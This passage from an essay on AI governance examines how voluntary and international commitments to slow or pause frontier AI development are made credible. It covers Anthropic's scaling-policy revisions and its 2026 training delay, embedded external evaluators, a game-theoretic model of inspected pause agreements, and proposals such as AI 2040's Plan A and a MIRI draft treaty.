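
Employers can still use machines that fall short of the contract's definition of full automation. In Virginia, cranes already stack containers by themselves, and a person takes remote control only to load a truck. These cranes need much less labour than ordinary ones. The contract also doesn't cover the West Coast, where dockworkers belong to a different union and employers have had the right to automate since 2008. And the union and employers can change the terms whenever both agree, without asking the shippers and consumers who pay for slower terminals.

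A developer's deployment limit rarely has a counterparty like the dockworkers. Customers have contracts with the developer, but most of them want the better model sooner. The people who would suffer from an accident have no contract with the developer. The developer's own staff are well placed to see a breach, but many of them own shares in the company and would gain from an early release.

### Deposits, investors and reputation

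A promiser can also put money at stake in advance. The Italian power company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points if it emitted more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Enel emitted 160 grams and had to pay its bondholders more.

The bondholders had good reason to insist on payment, and auditors could check the figure. To back a safety promise in the same way, a developer would need an equally clear test of whether it had kept the promise, and it would have to stake a large sum. Enel missed its target despite the penalty, and a developer might likewise choose to pay the penalty and release early.

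Under securities law, a company that sells shares to the public must truthfully describe the important facts about its business. If it doesn't, investors can sue, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case. That risk makes a promise in a prospectus more informative than one in an essay. But the law protects people who buy shares, so a company may drop a safety promise if it tells investors, and they may be glad that it did. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

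Reputation can enforce a commitment without a court, because staff can leave, customers can buy elsewhere, and governments can decide that voluntary promises are no longer enough. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff therefore gives a company a reason to keep a promise, as long as the people it wants to hire care about that promise.

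In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical situation. By then it had also dismissed employees who protested against a later contract with Israel. Wildeford allows that Google may have been right to change its mind, but objects that companies can withdraw such promises at any time, for any reason, and face few immediate consequences unless the public and governments keep watching.

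### Promises with a date or a number

Amazon announced a "one-year moratorium on police use" of its face recognition software, Rekognition, on 10 June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. It hoped Congress would pass rules within the year. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

Amazon later wrote the halt into its terms of service, which made it part of its contracts with customers. The terms are narrower than the announcement sounded, covering police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the FBI had begun a project with Rekognition, and Amazon replied that its halt applied only to face comparison.

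Amazon kept the promise, but this was unusually easy because police were a small part of its business and because IBM and Microsoft announced similar restrictions in the same week.

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to a new team working on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never came close to getting the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

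The wording made a breach hard to prove. OpenAI never published how much compute it had secured by July 2023, and it could have said it meant to supply most of the promised share in the later years. The promised amount would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute doubled every six months, 20 per cent of the July 2023 total would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total four years later.

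The same month, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights and label AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to grade each company on public evidence that it had met the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

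These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about how, because the details could help a thief. A company that scores zero may therefore have kept its word, but outsiders have no evidence that it did. Wang and colleagues want companies to support their public commitments with published evidence that others can verify.

### The Seoul pledge

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They had until the Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish a document setting out these plans.

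The deadline prompted a rush of publications. Wildeford, who was in Paris, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on the first day of the summit and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that second deadline in May, released its Grok 4 model in July and published the final framework on 20 August.

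By December 2025, Stelling and colleagues had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten had signed the commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and two, Nvidia and the coding company Magic, had joined later. The six original signatories not among the 12 were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu AI.

The pledge set no penalty and gave nobody the job of deciding whether a company had broken it. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking it, because the company had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published the model's safety information only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute ended there.

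### What the frameworks say about stopping

A company could publish its framework on time and still promise very little. Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8.

Their standard calls for if-then commitments that end in a pause if the safeguards fall short. Most of the frameworks instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions like halting development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Several measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others may lower theirs without breaking any promise.

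All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a definition, an outsider can't tell whether the conditions for a halt have been met. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. A risk executive or internal auditor might insist on a halt when the sales staff want a release.

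The low scores partly reflect how new the field is. To find out what companies could already do, Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any of them achieved on each criterion and combined these into one imaginary framework:

| Part of the framework | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
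| Analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

The gap is widest in governance, where a company could catch up without new science by copying arrangements from banks or airlines. The scores are limited because SaferAI staff helped develop the standard they scored against, and because they judged companies' documents rather than their practices, which may be better or worse. SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

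### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy has the longest history of revisions. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build models before it could meet the requirements for them. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe with AI, but said it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

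Version 2.0, released in October 2024, widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Anthropic also gave itself more time between tests and admitted that it had finished one earlier round three days late. Later versions dropped a 2023 promise to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model.

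The policy's main test came in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give novices substantial help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. To that extent the if-then commitment worked as intended. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement so that ASL-3 protection no longer had to stop theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the timing. Changing a requirement that late makes the next one less credible, even if the change is sensible.

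Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Without such a lead, it might continue even if its safeguards were inadequate. It instead committed to publishing regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it would grade its own progress. It separately set out its recommendations for the whole industry.

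Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- Tests had turned out too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- Governments had done less than the company hoped in 2023.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements, which include protecting weights from the best-equipped states.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors went ahead. Karnofsky, who by then worked there, defended the new version.

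Critics thought the company was dropping its promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that he understood the reasoning but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

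Kaplan's argument and the critics' are compatible. Keeping a promise to stop unilaterally may be a mistake if careless competitors would take over, but Anthropic could have foreseen that in 2023. Its employees, customers and regulators then had two and a half years to rely on the promise. The new version describes more honestly what the company would do but restrains it less.

### The delay of November 2026

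Nine months later Anthropic did delay a model, by at least six weeks. In his announcement of 30 November, Amodei said the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

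Besides delaying pre-training of its next frontier model, Anthropic was moving over 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. They included people who worked on pre-training and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that these are the teams that advance frontier AI. The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. The models already on sale stayed available.

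According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments and does not commit to them permanently. In the essay, Amodei calls them "first steps" that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. That wording does not oblige the company to delay the model after this one.

He describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

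The main objection is still that outsiders could not check either date. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pre-training one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The dates are also vague, since a move from November to January could mean anything from under five weeks to 13, and only the words "at least six weeks" narrow that range.

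Other readers answered that faking a delay would be a foolish risk. One expected an employee to expose it, and another thought Anthropic would not throw away its reputation for so small a gain. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the transfer of researchers as a further sacrifice by the company. These arguments from reputation are reasonable, but they don't give outsiders a way to check whether the delay was real.

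Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, provides better evidence, if Tech Trenches quotes it correctly. In it, the company said it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better. The Times Leader's report of the delay doesn't mention the filing, so the claim depends on Tech Trenches' quotations. They fit Amodei's account of the delay's length and one of his two reasons for it, preventing theft of the weights, but don't cover the other, alignment.

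If this is the same delay, Anthropic disclosed it before the month training was due to start, in a document where a false statement could lead to lawsuits. Tech Trenches takes that as a reason to believe the company really did postpone something. The November announcement would then be partly old news, which Anthropic had presented to investors as a business risk before presenting it to the public as leadership on safety.

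Anthropic can hardly break the promise about the date, because it allows the company either to start in January or to extend the delay. The promise to reach a higher standard of security and alignment first is harder to keep, and outsiders don't know what that standard is. After the pauses at AI companies in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

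### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, like that of an employee. Their tasks would include verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and reporting incidents. He took the idea partly from banking, where public supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

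METR's team started in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that they can publish their findings without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it may say so publicly without revealing the content, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

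Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for risks that arise while a company uses a model internally. An evaluator also learns little from such tests about whether the company's monitoring works. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But its reasoning applies directly to a delay in training, since someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell when training began.

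In an earlier study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic's public Risk Report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report alone could not have known.

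A company can limit what the public learns from such a study by redacting it, as Anthropic did. The terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. He also said the study was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators, whose terms allow fewer redactions.

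Six researchers may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says the comparison with banking works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of established procedure. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. thezvi adds that the researchers get less access than an employee would, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect.

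METR's independence is also incomplete. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also relies on for its own research and engineering. An evaluator that published something very damaging might fear losing both.

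The timing of METR's arrival makes the training delay easier to check, because its team was on site by 15 October, before the month when training was originally due to start. METR could compare the company's earlier plans with records of what the company's computers did in November and December, then publish whether the company had really postponed a training run. The terms that CNA and Clubic describe permit this but don't require METR to certify any particular promise. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait, since Amodei's essay names nobody to check it or to publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

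If METR found that Anthropic had started early, it could publish the finding but could not stop the run. The agencies that employ bank examiners can order a bank to change its conduct. Amodei's proposed law would add such powers and require every frontier developer to admit evaluators.

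## Commitments when a rival may not hold back

A national law binds only the developers within that country's reach. If they slow down and foreign competitors do not, the country may lose its lead without becoming any safer. A company that holds back alone faces the same problem.

### How long a leader can stop

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a foreign follower to the model used earlier to study risk ceilings and development deadlines. The follower is six months behind the leader in capability. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge.

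If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a, while copying closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. Starting from a gap of G₀, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. Suppose the follower begins by closing the gap at a rate of one sixth a month, and four fifths of that comes from copying. At that pace it would need six months. By the time half the gap is left, copying has lost half its effect, and the follower closes only a tenth of the original gap a month. The formula gives about 12 months in total.

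The 12 months, which nobody has measured, come from the AI Futures Project's estimate that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind. Gan calculates that copying would have to account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress for both figures to be true. If the follower relies less on copying than that, the leader has less time.

A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration that takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute. But its lead still shrinks, which would leave it less time to react if it later stopped altogether.

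### Why a ceiling at home can raise global risk

Some of the rules that make the leader's own development safer make the world more dangerous when the follower races. Gan's estimates of the chance of catastrophe are:

| Leader's policy | Global risk | Part from the leader | Part from the follower | Global risk if the follower's danger outlasts the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
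| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Lag on models used for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Fixed shares: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

(Some parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The ceiling reduces the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent when there is no follower, but raises global risk from 80 to 97 per cent when there is one. It slows the leader when its models are already very capable, and the follower gets close during the delay. Two dangerous programmes then run at the same time, and Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader would at full speed. A pause at the start delays the leader when models are least dangerous, and fixed shares spread the delay out.

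In the first three columns of figures, the first country to reach AI better than the top human experts is assumed to end the danger from both programmes, for example by using that AI to block the other one. In the last column, there is no such assumption, and the follower's development continues to its end. The risk is then at least 86 per cent under every policy in the table, so the leader can do little to reduce it by restraining only itself.

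Under the first assumption, a 12-month joint pause leaves a risk of 27 per cent, only slightly less than the 29 per cent for a unilateral one. But a joint pause can last longer, because a leader that pauses alone loses first place after a year. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 per cent, and one of 36 months cuts it to 2.3 per cent. Without the assumption, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

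### The agreement game

Two countries that would both gain from a pause may still be unable to agree on one, because each would gain even more by cheating. Gan models this as a game with invented values. Each country values survival at 1 and control of advanced AI at a further 4. The rivals split the 4 equally if both pause or both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value.

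| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to this country |
|---|---|---|
| Only this country advances | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Both advance | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Only the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

A country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

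Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both end up with 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Let p be the chance of a timely discovery. Cheating is then worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which falls below 2.5 once p exceeds about 32 per cent. Inspectors could therefore miss two cheats in three and cheating would still leave a country worse off on average. A government that feared a reckless rival would want a higher chance of discovery, because at this level of monitoring a country that cheats anyway will probably succeed.

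The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable in the example because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

Each country will pay at most 1.5 for inspections, because that is what it gains from the agreement (2.5 − 1.0). The faster a cheat could catch up, the more monitoring countries need. If a secret programme needs a year to overtake the leader, inspectors have a year to find it. If it needs six months, inspectors must be twice as likely to find it in any given month.

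### Why an agreement has a clock

During a pause both countries go on installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the gap faster. The cost of adequate monitoring therefore rises until it exceeds 1.5:

| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country |
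|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The two countries can sustain cooperation through month 18.9. After that, deterrence is still technically possible, but they would rather race than maintain it. An inspection standard written for the first month also becomes too weak. A year into the pause, finding a secret programme ten months after it began would be too late, even though the same delay would have been acceptable at the start.

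Other assumptions give other dates:

| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The country that finds a violation needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in an open race | 2.9 |
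| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides, without making cheating more attractive. When monitoring costs half as much, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the length of the 36-month pause. Beyond that limit, the leader is due to restart before a rival that cheats could catch up.

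These dates depend heavily on values that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence supports the value of 4 for control or the price of inspections. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that their visits cost money but reveal no military secrets. Being overtaken during the pause counts as a decisive loss, yet in the calibration a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the top-expert level first, because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is in front. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

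The leader could cheat too. Gan assumes that the time available to catch cheating stays fixed at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end in month 12.4.

More danger doesn't always make agreement easier. Gan's broader scenario puts the risk from a race at 80 per cent, twice the figure in the game. At that level, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable until after six months of safety research. Cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

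### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a dated agreement between rivals is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this as the "least bad plan" it knows of. Co-author Thomas Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

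| Date | What happens | What must be true by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence | Both governments fear the race enough to admit inspectors, and can account for nearly all AI chips |
| 2035 | Both pause at the level of top human experts | They can tell when AI has reached that level, and can trust it to help with safety research |
| 2040 | Development restarts | Researchers know how to keep superintelligence under control |

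Each side would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in audited clusters and would have to publish their research methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion at first.

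The first date may already be too late, because Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the scenario's agreement begins. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Gan's figure of 81 per cent for copying fits his argument but is not independent evidence for it, because Gan derived the figure from the AI Futures Project's own guesses.

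Under the plan, the pause lasts until 2040 or until someone has solved the problem of control, whichever is later, so it could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem in a decade, and he is counting on a large population of trustworthy expert-level AIs to do most of the work during the pause.

Plan A puts the chance that something like its proposal happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

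Under the plan, countries would use tradable limits on compute to keep output from more than doubling in a year. Growth would still reach about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs by 2037. Semafor's reviewer found that part persuasive but thought the politics read "a bit like a fairy tale". Kokotajlo replied that he was aiming for careful analysis and hoped more politically skilled people would make it persuasive.

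### What critics of Plan A expect to go wrong

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects to the growth in compute. The deal holds back software improvements from about 2030, while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI could improve itself much faster than if nobody had signed it. This is the same mechanism as Gan's clock, over a longer period.

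Kokotajlo acknowledges the danger and wants countries to destroy the data centres built since an agreement was made if that agreement breaks down. If both sides did so, they would return to their original positions. But each government would have to give up its most valuable machines when it trusted the other least, and whichever waited longer would gain an enormous lead. The promise to destroy the data centres therefore needs its own means of enforcement.

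Plan A also deliberately lets other countries catch up with the leader, so that no company or government can monopolise AI. In Gan's game, this makes an agreement harder to police. If two equal countries each need a 12-month lead for a decisive advantage, cooperation ends in month 12.4. If compute doubled once a year, roughly the pace Forethought describes for 2033 to 2040, cooperation would end in about month 22 under Gan's formula, still far short of five years. The comparison is rough, because Gan's example freezes AI when it can automate coding, and Plan A freezes it at a much higher level.

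Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China may be unacceptable in Washington. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but a deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Both governments may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should be ahead when the pause begins.

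Others want to stop for longer. The scenario describes a complete halt, called Plan S, as a serious alternative. It predicts that any such halt would eventually collapse, and warns that secret projects may become more likely to succeed the longer it lasts. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 illustrates the reasoning with the START nuclear arms treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years. If the race will resume anyway, it is better to restart it on purpose under good conditions.

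A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted penalties for spreading new AI methods, because an efficient enough method could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's secret research, both governments would learn of such a method, and either could use it without the other knowing. Kokotajlo was open to stricter controls but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

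### A halt without a date

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, sets no date for a restart. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt dangerous work until it can proceed safely, possibly for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

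- Researchers have solved problems of AI alignment reliably for years and agree on which methods work.
- Strong controls prevent the misuse and spread of dangerous AI.
- A single, globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. This would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

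A limit on compute alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of what it was every year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, below the level that requires monitoring. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence, and uses interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

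They think a national pause would not be enough. They think a unilateral American pause might gain around six months, half of Gan's figure, before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between America and China without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else overtook both. Under the draft, countries that stay outside would face pressure, beginning with sanctions and export controls on chips.

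Scher and colleagues reject a fixed short pause because nobody knows how long the technical problem will take to solve. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Leaders can end a long halt early more easily than they can extend one that is about to expire. Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to consent to a lasting change in the thresholds, so either could keep the halt in force by refusing.

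Plan A allows much more compute and more capable AI, so people receive large benefits while they wait, but its collapse would become more dangerous each year. The draft gives up most of those benefits to keep capabilities where they are. It still leaves existing chips in place, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty might build superintelligence quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but would require a much greater sacrifice. The draft also has less political support than Plan A. Scher and colleagues say the will to adopt it does not yet exist, and they propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

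### Promises that wait for others

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It said a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify, Channels TV reported. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had already made the company's promise to delay depend on how far it was ahead of competitors.

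If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word, and each can blame the other. A vague condition makes this easier, since a company can always name one more competitor that hasn't joined or one more doubt about verification. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise has a related weakness, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met the description.

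The usual reply is that a company or country that stops alone loses influence over safety standards, may lose its best staff to laboratories that are still building, and lets less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made a similar argument when the company dropped its general promise to pause. In Gan's calibration, the reply holds only for long pauses, since a country with a six-month lead can stop for up to a year before its rival overtakes it.

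The leader could promise to pause for part of that interval, say four months, without conditions, and to extend the pause only if named rivals had joined by the end. It would give up some of its lead, but it would show that it was willing to stop, and it would remove its rivals' excuse that someone else should go first. The offer would be weaker from a company whose competitors are only weeks behind.

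Drafters can also state when a conditional promise takes effect. The Montreal Protocol bound its first members once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. An AI agreement could likewise specify which companies must join or what share of world compute its members must control, which body decides whether that condition has been met, and the date the pause would then start. Fixing these terms in advance would prevent signatories from adding their own conditions later.

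### Promising not to use a lead

If a pause leaves one country ahead, the other has to trust it not to misuse its advantage. China might fear that the United States would use far more powerful AI to disable China's nuclear forces or overthrow its government. If that fear were strong enough, China might attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. Such a promise might also ease the dispute that Friedman describes, because a rival that feels safe has less need to catch up.

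A country's promise of restraint may fail for two reasons. First, the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, and a penalty that looks severe today may do little to deter a country that dominates the world and has grown vastly richer. Second, intentions change. A government that sincerely promises restraint may lose an election, or its leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

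Because of these obstacles, most of the ways states normally make promises believable fail. A public pledge puts a country's reputation at stake, but it restrains an aggressive government only if losing that reputation would outweigh the gain from domination. Spending money up front to show good faith works even less well. An aggressive government has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to avoid being attacked before it is ready, so it would pay too, and rivals could not tell the two apart.

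Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising, because the country making it gets it back only by keeping its word. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be enormous to matter, and a dominant power might take it back by force, though that power would then have to strike both the host and its own enemy at the same time.

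They also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and systems that automatically disable American assets if the United States strikes first. Both depend on sensors that neither side can fool. Rivals would also have to be sure that America had no other weapons or AI systems hidden elsewhere, which is very hard to prove.

The government could take more modest steps now. It could ensure that the documents specifying how American AI models should behave include respect for other countries' sovereignty. It could also give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, and keep up regular talks. Some of these steps could backfire, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are close.

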